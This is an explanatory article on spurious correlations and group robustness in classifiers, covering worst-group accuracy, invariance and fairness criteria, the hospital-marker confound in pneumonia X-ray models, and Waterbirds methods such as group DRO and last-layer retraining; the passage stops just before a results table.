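# Should a Classifier Ignore Group Attributes? Invariance, Accuracy by Group and Missing Group Labels

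## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the kinds of invariance

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "waterbird" or "landbird", or patients' records into "ill" or "healthy". The correct category is called the label, and the classifier's output is a prediction of the label. Many classifiers make far more mistakes on some groups of people or pictures than on others, often because they rely on something like the scenery behind the bird or the sex of the patient. A developer who discovers this can try to make the classifier ignore the attribute that marks the group, or try to make it more accurate for the group. A classifier can achieve either without the other.

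### How a good average hides a bad group

A feature is any property of an input that can inform a prediction, such as the shape of a bird's beak or the water behind the bird. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and developers don't list their features by hand. The network computes a long list of numbers from the input, called its representation, and a short final step turns those numbers into a prediction. In standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), the developer chooses the network with the lowest average error on a set of examples with known labels.

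Average accuracy weights each group by its size. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Of the 162,770 training photographs, 1,387 (under 1%) show blond men, so a classifier could get every blond man wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. With standard training, the network was 94.8% accurate on new photographs overall but 41.1% accurate in its worst group. It was at least 99.9% accurate in every group on the training photographs, so training accuracy did not reveal the gap.

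*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports results by group for another network trained on the same task. Its average accuracy was 95.6%, with 99.3% for men who were not blond, 95.1% for women who were not blond, 89.1% for blond women and 47.2% for blond men. An audit that compared men with women would have missed most of this variation, because few of the men are blond and the network did very well on the rest.

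For this reason researchers usually form groups from an attribute and a label together. A group is a subset of the data such as "blond men" or "waterbirds photographed on land", and a group label is a record of which group an example belongs to. (The group label is separate from the label that the classifier predicts, though the names invite confusion.) Worst-group accuracy is then the lowest accuracy in any group. In the notation of Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, for a classifier f and test data D_g from each group g:

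WGA(f) = min over g of Acc(f, D_g)

A classifier has group robustness if this number is high, including in groups where a correlation common in the training data fails.

Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete measure of quality. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that, on representative datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct. In medicine, low precision means that many of the people told they are ill are healthy.

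Accuracy on blond men is low both because the group is small and because sex predicts hair colour in these photographs, so a network can lower its average error by using sex. A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but the developer does not want the classifier to use it. Whether a feature is spurious is therefore partly a judgement about the task. Often a spurious feature and a legitimate one fit the training data about equally well, and what the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a bias of deep networks towards simple patterns, which favours a background over the more intricate shape of an object.

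### Three meanings of "blind"

Simply withholding an attribute from a classifier rarely makes the classifier blind to it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points to redundant encodings, meaning that other features allow a good guess at the missing one. The CelebA networks, for example, never received anyone's sex as an input, but the faces they did receive allow a good guess at it.

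Researchers therefore ask for invariance, a condition on what the classifier computes rather than on its input. Let X be the input, Y the true label, A the attribute, Z the representation computed from X, and Ŷ the prediction. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two conditions on Z that earlier work often treated as one.

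Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group that the attribute defines:

Z ⊥ A, or p(z | a) = p(z) for every a

Someone who saw only Z would learn nothing about A. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among examples with the same label:

Z ⊥ A | Y, or p(z | y, a) = p(z | y) for every a and y

In a medical example, the representations of ill men and ill women must have the same distribution, and so must those of healthy men and healthy women. If a larger share of men than women are ill, the overall distributions for men and women may still differ.

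To check either condition, researchers measure decodability by training a second, small classifier to predict the group from the representation and seeing how much better it does than guessing. Parikh and colleagues note that a representation containing only symptoms will still reveal sex to some extent if the symptoms differ between the sexes. So decodability does not establish that the original classifier uses sex as a shortcut. The result also depends on the dataset used for the check.

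Counterfactual invariance concerns single inputs instead of distributions. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common test of software that judges whether a review is favourable: replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" and see whether the verdict changes. Let X(a) be the input as it would have been had the attribute been a, with all else left fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if

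f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

Unlike marginal invariance, counterfactual invariance allows a classifier to call men ill more often than women if illness really is more common among men, provided that no individual's prediction would change with the attribute alone. Nobody ever observes the same case with a different attribute, so Veitch and colleagues conclude that ordinary data cannot confirm the condition directly. When the attribute is a word in a review, an editor can at least substitute another word. For a chest X-ray, it is hard even to define the substitution, because changing the patient's sex would also change their anatomy, and someone has to decide which anatomical features to hold fixed.

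### Three criteria for predictions

The literature on fairness has its own criteria, which apply to a classifier's outputs and say nothing about its representation. For a yes-or-no prediction and an attribute with two values, demographic parity requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only people whose true label is the same:

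P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, this makes the true-positive rates equal, so the classifier detects the same fraction of ill people in each group. For y = 0, it makes the false-positive rates equal, so the classifier wrongly calls the same fraction of healthy people ill in each group.

Calibration by group applies to classifiers that give a risk R instead of a flat yes or no. Within each group, cases given a risk of p must turn out positive with frequency p:

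P(Y = 1 | R = p, A = a) = p for every a

If a tool assigns a 20% risk of illness to some men and some women, about a fifth of those men and a fifth of those women should turn out to be ill. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that without this calibration, the same score means different things for different people, which gives decision-makers a reason to treat them differently. The paper also recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Critics argued that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Others replied, based on later analyses, that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. One could accept both claims, because the criticism was about error rates and the reply was about calibration.

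### Two groups of 1,000

Take two groups of 1,000 people each. In one, 300 people have a disease; in the other, 100 do.

A perfect classifier identifies all 400 ill people and calls nobody else ill. Its accuracy is 100% in both groups, and it satisfies equalized odds, with a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in each. But it calls 30% of one group ill and 10% of the other, so it violates demographic parity. Its representation cannot be marginally invariant, because any representation that perfectly separates the ill from the healthy must be distributed differently in a group with three times the rate of illness. One of Hardt and colleagues' central objections to demographic parity is that it rules out the perfect predictor when outcome rates differ between groups.

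A classifier that predicts "healthy" for every input, with the same constant representation for everyone, is marginally, class-conditionally and counterfactually invariant. It satisfies demographic parity, because it makes no positive predictions in either group, and even equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates are zero in both. Its accuracy is 70% in one group and 90% in the other, even though it detects none of the 400 ill people.

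The classifier's worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined. If the attribute alone defines them, it is 70%. If the attribute and label together define them, two of the four groups consist of ill people, and worst-group accuracy is zero.

The constant classifier is an extreme case, but the two aims can also diverge when the feature to be removed is plainly irrelevant. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which several spurious features help to predict the label and the evidence from each is added together. Suppose the task is to recognise a type of car. The car itself contributes 1 point towards the right answer, while the background and a nearby object contribute 2 points each, for or against. In a picture with the usual background and a misleading object, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the classifier is right. If it ignores the background,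 the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and it is wrong, because the background no longer cancels out the misleading object. In this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as the classifier learns to ignore more of the spurious features, but the accuracy of a particular group can, and the people in that group may reasonably object.

So invariance and accuracy by group are different aims, and a developer has to say which one is wanted.

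### Who has recorded the groups?

Either aim is easier to pursue when the examples have group labels. Yang and colleagues distinguish three situations, and the differences between them matter a great deal in practice.

A developer who has group labels for all the data can train a classifier directly for its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues do this by minimizing the largest of the groups' average losses (a loss is a numerical penalty for error) instead of the average loss over all the data. The obstacle is that group labels are expensive to collect. For online comments, for instance, annotators must mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

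Often only a small validation set has group labels. Developers hold these examples back to compare candidate models and settings. Papers that advertise robustness "without training group labels" generally mean this situation. *ProME* (2026), for example, trains its representation without group labels, but uses validation data with group labels to fit the final step of the classifier and select the model. These few labels can make a large difference. Liu and colleagues train a second model that gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the second model's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when they chose the settings by worst-group validation accuracy, and 62.5% when they chose them by average validation accuracy.

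The set of examples with group labels can be very small. Liu and colleagues reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy after cutting the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, or 119 photographs, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.8% with a reference set of roughly 60 labelled photographs. Many developers could therefore label enough examples in an afternoon.

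Without group labels, nobody can compute accuracy by group. One substitute is to select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires only class labels. Across six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models selected this way had worst-group accuracy averaging 1.8 points below the best that any stopping point would have given. For models selected by overall accuracy, the gap was 15.0 points. This is encouraging, but measuring it required test data with group labels, so a developer who has none cannot tell whether the rule has worked.

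### What can stand in for group labels

Alavi, drawing on earlier work, notes that nobody can, in general, identify the spurious feature without outside knowledge, because two different causal structures can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

Group labels themselves depend on knowing which attribute to suspect. Somebody suspected that sex mattered to the hair-colour classifier before anyone sorted the photographs by sex. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out more generally that methods with group annotations assume the relevant group structure is known. This knowledge is therefore useful even before any labelling, because the developer then knows what to record for those 60 or 119 examples.

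A developer may instead know only how small the smallest group could be. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed that this is enough for a guarantee. Their method considers every reweighting of the data within a certain distance r of the original (they use the chi-squared divergence), and minimizes the average loss under the worst of them. If every group makes up at least a share α of the population, then setting

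r = (1/α − 1)²

ensures that the worst reweighted loss is at least as high as the loss of any group, whoever belongs to it. Pushing the former down therefore limits the latter. For a smallest group of 20%, r is 16; for 10%, it is 81; for a group as rare as the blond men in CelebA, it is about 13,500. The guarantee thus becomes very demanding for tiny groups, and it covers reweightings that correspond to no real group. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such broad protection can produce overly pessimistic models, which is why they preferred to define groups in advance.

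A developer may also know that certain edits don't change the label. A waterbird is still a waterbird when someone replaces the lake behind it with a forest, so the developer can train on edited photographs without knowing which group each one came from. However, the edits need to leave the object itself unchanged. In one of Alavi's simulations, with otherwise noise-free data, worst-group accuracy fell to zero when just one of 1,000 edits altered the object, although a standard penalty on large weights restored some tolerance for such errors.

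Finally, a developer may know where the data came from. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as one of several hospitals, and the link between a spurious feature and the label may differ between environments. If a feature predicts illness in one hospital but not in another, the developer has reason to distrust it, and can notice the difference knowing only which hospital each record came from.

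## A metal marker on chest X-rays: what makes a feature irrelevant

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* gives a well-known example of a feature that predicts illness at some hospitals and not at others. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, a lung infection, in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

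This difference was partly real, since most Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling probably also contributed, because the software used for the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

### A classifier that could recognise the hospital

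Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, and 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either of the original hospitals. The combined figure of 0.931 is misleading because many of the comparisons behind it pair an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and a classifier can get those right just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate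 had an AUC of 0.861.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
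|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but none of this advantage carried over to Indiana. The uneven rates may also have made the networks worse there, but this is less certain because only 39 Indiana images had the pneumonia label and the confidence intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 in the first row, 0.645 to 0.819 in the balanced one).

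Balancing the hospitals can require discarding data. The network trained on the full, very uneven data scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.732 for the one trained on balanced data. These intervals overlap too, but the obvious explanation for the difference is that the first network had several times as many images to learn from.

Technicians place a metal marker in the corner of a chest X-ray to show which side of the patient is which, and hospitals do this in slightly different ways. In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to the network's output highlighted the marker.

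Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write that the pneumonia classifier itself learned to detect the marker, but the heatmaps come from the network that identified hospitals. It is reasonable to infer from the results above that the pneumonia classifier used the marker too, but the heatmaps don't show this. There is more direct evidence for COVID. Li et al. (2023), in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, cite work in which diagnostic models became significantly worse once researchers removed cues such as hospital tags.

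Painting over the marker probably wouldn't have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect this is because hospitals take, process and compress images in subtly different ways.

Even one hospital can contain several such environments. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. So a developer could record the hospital for every image and still miss the relevant group, which here was the department.

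### Four objections to the marker

The marker was strongly associated with pneumonia in the pooled data, so a lack of association can't be why it is the wrong feature to use.

Bell and Wang studied how machine-learning researchers answer questions like this. They searched a paper database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and were free to read. They drew 200 at random, discarded the low-quality and irrelevant ones, and were left with 49. They then added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Both read and coded all 65 papers separately, then agreed on a set of themes.

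Bell and Wang found that researchers give four reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalize to new data, a human would not use it, or it is harmful. A paper may include more than one, and Bell and Wang don't claim that the list is complete. The sorting relies on two readers' judgement, so it is better evidence that researchers give all four reasons than that the reasons are clearly distinct.

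Researchers still cite irrelevance as a reason to ignore a feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a mathematical study of a small network, describes spurious correlations as predictive in training but "irrelevant to the target function". In the model it analyses, the spurious feature competes with the genuine one and eventually suppresses it, which shows why an irrelevant feature can do damage. A pneumonia classifier that learned to read markers might likewise learn less about lungs.

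Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task, even for the marker, which looks clearly irrelevant. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in which a person poses with a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, including "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person". The only correct label is therefore "tench", and the person is irrelevant. If "angler" had been a category, the person would have been highly relevant. Similarly, the marker was an excellent feature for the network whose task was to name the hospital.

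"Detect pneumonia" can mean judging whether the lungs in the image show signs of pneumonia, or estimating the probability that the patient has it. The hospital matters for the second task. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung is five times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has about a 72% chance of pneumonia if the starting rate is 34.2%, as at Mount Sinai, but only about 6% if it is 1.2%, as at NIH. A classifier that used the shadow but ignored the hospital would give both patients the same risk, so it would be badly calibrated for at least one hospital.

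**Generalizability.** *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a precise version of this reason. Divide the input into two parts, x_c and x_s. The first is a core feature and the second a spurious one if

p_train(x_c | y) = p_test(x_c | y), but p_train(x_s | y) ≠ p_test(x_s | y)

Among examples with a given label, the core feature has the same distribution in training and testing, while the spurious feature does not. The marker fits this description of a spurious feature well. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases from NIH and Mount Sinai were from Mount Sinai, so a classifier could associate that hospital's markers with pneumonia, but the association was useless in Indiana.

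However, the definition refers to a particular test distribution. If the test consists of new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, the marker is a core feature. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which distributions they have in mind. Researchers can't mean all possible distributions, because every correlation fails in some distribution, and every feature would then be spurious. Even signs of disease in the lungs might not meet a strict standard, because a hospital with sicker patients will see more extensive pneumonia, so lungs labeled "pneumonia" will look different there.

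A feature can also generalize but be of little use. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. A classifier that associated portable scans with pneumonia might do well at many hospitals but add nothing to what doctors already knew about those patients.

**Human-likeness.** No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, though one might well use the information it carries. As Zech and colleagues point out, doctors diagnose pneumonia from the X-ray together with the patient's history and symptoms, and a doctor who knows that a patient comes from a ward full of very sick people will reasonably think pneumonia more likely.

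In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used clinical context from before the X-ray to estimate how likely each patient was to have a condition. Models tended to do worse on patients for whom this probability was high. Performance also fell when the researchers matched or reweighted patients so that the earlier context no longer predicted the label. A good score on ordinary data may therefore depend on the mix of patients as well as on how well the model reads X-rays.

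Bell and Wang raise two broader difficulties. Most research on human perception has used participants from Western, rich and educated societies, and some findings about vision differ substantially in other societies, so it's unclear whose way of seeing a classifier should copy. In medicine, developers also often hope their classifiers will do better than people. If a classifier found a real sign of disease that no radiologist had noticed, the sign would fail the test of human-likeness, but removing it for that reason would be perverse.

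**Harmfulness.** A classifier that uses the marker could also harm patients. At the rates in the data, the pooled test set of Zech and colleagues contained roughly 2,870 pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai and 270 from NIH. With that mix, a tool used at both sites could detect 95% of all cases and still miss more than half of those from NIH. A classifier that lowered a patient's risk score whenever it recognised an NIH marker would make such misses more likely.

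But harm is also hard to define. Bell and Wang observe that researchers treat the link between sex and hair colour in the CelebA photographs as spurious because sex is a sensitive attribute, although a wrong guess about hair colour is unlikely to do much damage. Conversely, a correlation can be true and stable and still be harmful to use. Most nurses are women, but it is fair to criticise an image generator that responds to the word "nurse" only with pictures of women. The right output depends on whether the pictures should show the world as it is or as it could be. Using the marker could also help some patients and harm others. If the two hospitals shared a queue for urgent readings, ranking Mount Sinai patients first would mean that more of the ill patients were seen early, but ill patients at NIH would wait longer.

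### Would a causal definition be better?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, a definition that seems to avoid these difficulties. On a common account, one variable causes another if intervening to change the first would also change the second. Some machine-learning papers adopt this definition of spurious, including *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, which describes spurious features as predictive on average but not causally related to the label. The marker is spurious in this sense because moving it to another corner would not change the patient's lungs.

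Bell and Wang use an example about the moon to show that a spurious correlation can still be useful. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range and night-time light are correlated although neither causes the other. The tidal range is large at both full moon and new moon, so very bright and very dark nights both predict a large range. The correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is dependable because the moon's orbit is regular, and predicting the tides from the brightness of the night might work fairly well. Bell and Wang contrast it with a correlation between the moon's phase and air quality that arose by chance in one sample and disappeared in a new one. A developer has good reason to avoid relying on a chance correlation, but much less reason to avoid a dependable one.

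A more awkward consequence of the causal definition is that the best evidence in the X-ray counts as spurious too. The definition requires a legitimate feature to be a cause of the disease, but the shadows on the lungs are an effect of pneumonia. Erasing a shadow from the image would not cure the patient, and neither would moving the marker.

Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, avoid this problem by considering what causes the label instead of what causes the disease. They assume that annotators assign labels only by looking at the image. A non-spurious feature is then a sufficient cause of the label: its presence is enough to make an annotator assign it. They measure this with the probability of sufficiency, a quantity from the theory of causation. For a feature Z and a label Y that are each either present (1) or absent (0), it is

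PS = P(Y would be 1 if Z were set to 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding a feature would produce the label "dog", among pictures that have neither the feature nor the label. It is high for a dog's face and low for grass, even if most dogs in the collection stand on grass.

On this account, the shadow on the lung is legitimate and the marker is not, which seems right. But the result depends on where the labels came from. Zech and colleagues took theirs from radiologists' reports, so the shadow plausibly did cause the label. A radiologist who also knew the patient's history would already violate Wang and Jordan's assumption. And if the label came from a laboratory test for infection, nothing in the image would cause it, and the account would no longer separate the shadow from the marker. (Counterfactual invariance, another causal criterion, likewise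 depends on more than the data.)

At the other extreme, some researchers define spurious correlation without reference to causation. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute a and a label y as spuriously correlated whenever P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). By that standard, any informative attribute is spurious, including a shadow on the lung as well as a metal marker. The definition is a reasonable way to list possible shortcuts, and *UNMASK* follows it with a causal analysis of which ones the classifier relies on. But this analysis doesn't determine which attributes the classifier should use.

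### A measure that needs the answer first

Could a calculation on the dataset settle the matter? Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, propose a measure of how spurious a dataset is, which a developer can compute before training any classifier. Call the core features F (for foreground) and the spurious ones B (for background). Partial information decomposition splits the total information that the two provide about the label Y into four parts, none of them negative:

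I(Y; F, B) = Uni(Y: F | B) + Uni(Y: B | F) + Red(Y: F, B) + Syn(Y: F, B)

The first two terms are unique information, which only F or only B provides. Redundant information is available from either one alone, and synergistic information only from both together.

The difference is clear in simple cases where F, B and the label are each one bit. If the label always equals F, and B is a coin toss, all the information about the label is unique to F. If F and B are both exact copies of the label, all of it is redundant, and a classifier could use either. If F and B are independent coin tosses and the label is 1 only when they differ, all of it is synergistic, because neither predicts the label alone but together they determine it. Halder and colleagues use the decomposition to predict whether a classifier needs the core feature, the spurious feature, either one or both. Across six benchmark datasets,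 their measure agreed with post-training results such as worst-group accuracy.

That is useful as a warning, but somebody first has to divide the input into F and B. The decomposition treats the two symmetrically, so swapping their names would only swap the two unique terms. No calculation on training data alone can supply the division, so it has to come from outside knowledge.

Dividing an image into F and B is fairly easy for photographs of birds, and the method includes a step that segments images, but X-rays are harder to divide. A developer might call the lungs F and everything else B, which would correctly place the marker in B. But most regions of an NIH image can each reveal the hospital, so some of the hospital's traces almost certainly lie over the lungs, and the calculation would count them as core.

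### In the eye of the beholder?

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what a developer or user intends or expects, and rarely on a property of the data.

The first part of this is well supported. In the same data, the marker is a good feature for identifying the hospital but a bad one for assessing the lungs. It doesn't follow that there is nothing to be right or wrong about, as the slogan suggests. Whether a dose of medicine is too high depends on the patient's weight, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Whether a feature is spurious can likewise depend on the task and the place of use without depending on what anybody thinks.

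Suppose that a clinic in Indiana wants to know which of its outpatients have signs of pneumonia on their X-rays. Write L for the state of the lungs in the image and M for the marker. The marker is irrelevant to this clinic's predictions if

Y ⊥ M | L, among the clinic's own patients

that is, if someone who already knew what the lungs looked like would learn nothing more about the label from the marker. This is either true or false in Indiana, and a developer who expects the marker to help there can be mistaken. The same condition is very likely false for the pooled patients of NIH and Mount Sinai, and that too is a fact. Much of the disagreement between Bell and Wang's four reasons is a disagreement about which question to ask. They say themselves that judging relevance requires a clear specification of the task, which is hard to square with the slogan if one takes it literally.

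Fixing the task and the place of use still leaves some choices, partly because the place can change. If the clinic buys new scanners or starts to accept inpatients, a harmless feature may become misleading, so the developer has to forecast which conditions will last. That is a question of fact, though the forecast can be wrong.

Harm is a different kind of reason to exclude a feature, because it can apply even when the feature improves predictions at the place of use and will go on improving them. The developer could write that reason into the task from the start, for example by requiring the tool to detect the same share of pneumonia cases at both hospitals. That would restore a definite answer, but the task description would then depend on a contested judgement. Whether ill patients at NIH should wait longer because most of the other people X-rayed there are healthy can't be settled with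 X-ray data.

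## Waterbirds: raising worst-group accuracy with and without group labels

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study reliance on backgrounds. They made every picture by combining two others, so they know which parts are bird and which are background. With an X-ray, nobody can say exactly which parts reflect the patient and which reflect the hospital. Researchers have since used Waterbirds to test many methods for raising worst-group accuracy, some that use group labels for every picture and some that use none.

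### The photographs and the four groups

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs, using outlines that came with the collection, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. Seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, count as waterbirds. All other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. The classifier has to decide whether the bird in each picture is a waterbird or a landbird.

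In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. The accuracies below are for a network that Liu and colleagues trained in the standard way.

| Group | Training pictures | Validation pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73%) | 467 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (4%) | 466 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1%) | 133 | 72.6% |
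| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22%) | 133 | 96.3% |

The network's average accuracy was 97.3%, but it misclassified 27% of the waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would be right for 95% of the training pictures and wrong for every picture in the two groups where the bird and background don't match. The network got almost three quarters of these mismatched pictures right, so it must have learned something about the birds themselves.

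Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets have half of each kind of bird on each background. Sagawa and colleagues did this to measure accuracy in the rare groups. With the training proportions, a validation set of this size would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would change that group's accuracy by 7 points. They weight each group by its share of the training set when reporting average accuracy, so the average mostly reflects images in which the bird and background match.

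### Group distributionally robust optimization

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is the method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses. Let θ be the network's adjustable weights, ℓ the loss on one picture, and n_g the number of training pictures in group g. The objective is

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(x, y; θ), with the sum over the pictures in group g

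The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the objective in standard training, but whenever their average loss is the highest of any group, that loss is the entire group DRO objective.

The algorithm approaches this objective gradually, because networks learn in many small steps. It keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes a training picture, multiplies the weight of that picture's group by exp(η × loss), and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. With η at its usual value of 0.01, a picture with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight by about 2% before the rescaling. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over the network until their losses fall.

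This objective is not enough by itself, because a large network can memorise all 4,795 training pictures. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with ordinary settings, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and group DRO reached 76.9%. On the CelebA photographs, both reached 41.1%.

They then made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger, so that the network could no longer fit every picture. Standard training now fit the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, while group DRO's rose to 84.6%. The remaining errors were closely related to group size: accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. So they added C/√n_g to each group's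 loss, where C is a number that the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, which gives the smaller groups more weight in training. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%, with an average of 93.5%.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture. It also needs them for the validation pictures, because Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the penalty, the value of C, and when to stop training. The finished classifier needs no group labels to make predictions.

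The method can also help when the groups are only approximately right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four distracting attributes such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used sex itself and 37.8% for standard training with the same strong penalty.

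A simpler way to use the same labels is to show the network pictures from each group equally often. That gave 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, slightly below group DRO. On a language task, however, it did slightly worse than standard training, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group and became less accurate on others.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer turns the representation into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) observed that standard training produces features of both the object and the background. They proposed deep feature reweighting, which keeps the representation and replaces only the last layer.

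The developer first trains a network on all the data in the standard way, then discards its last layer. The developer then runs a small set of other pictures, which must contain equal numbers from each group, through the remaining layers and records their representations. Finally, the developer fits a new last layer to these representations with logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each number in a representation a weight.

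A representation with just two numbers illustrates why this can work. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and both are measured with some error. In the original training data, the background number agrees with the label 95% of the time, so giving it a large weight reduces the average loss. In the balanced data, it agrees exactly half the time, so a weight on it would push as many pictures towards the wrong answer as towards the right one, and logistic regression sets that weight close to zero. The same principle applies to real representations, though they are much less tidy.

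The network can be trained without group labels, but, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out, retraining its last layer requires them because the developer has to know the groups to balance them. The pictures for retraining usually come from the validation set, which can supply at most 532 balanced across the four groups (133 each). Other methods use the labelled validation pictures only to choose settings, so comparisons slightly favour this method.

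Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the procedure to find out what group DRO actually improves. They trained networks in several ways, replaced the last layer of each, and compared worst-group accuracy before and after. These are their results on Waterbirds:

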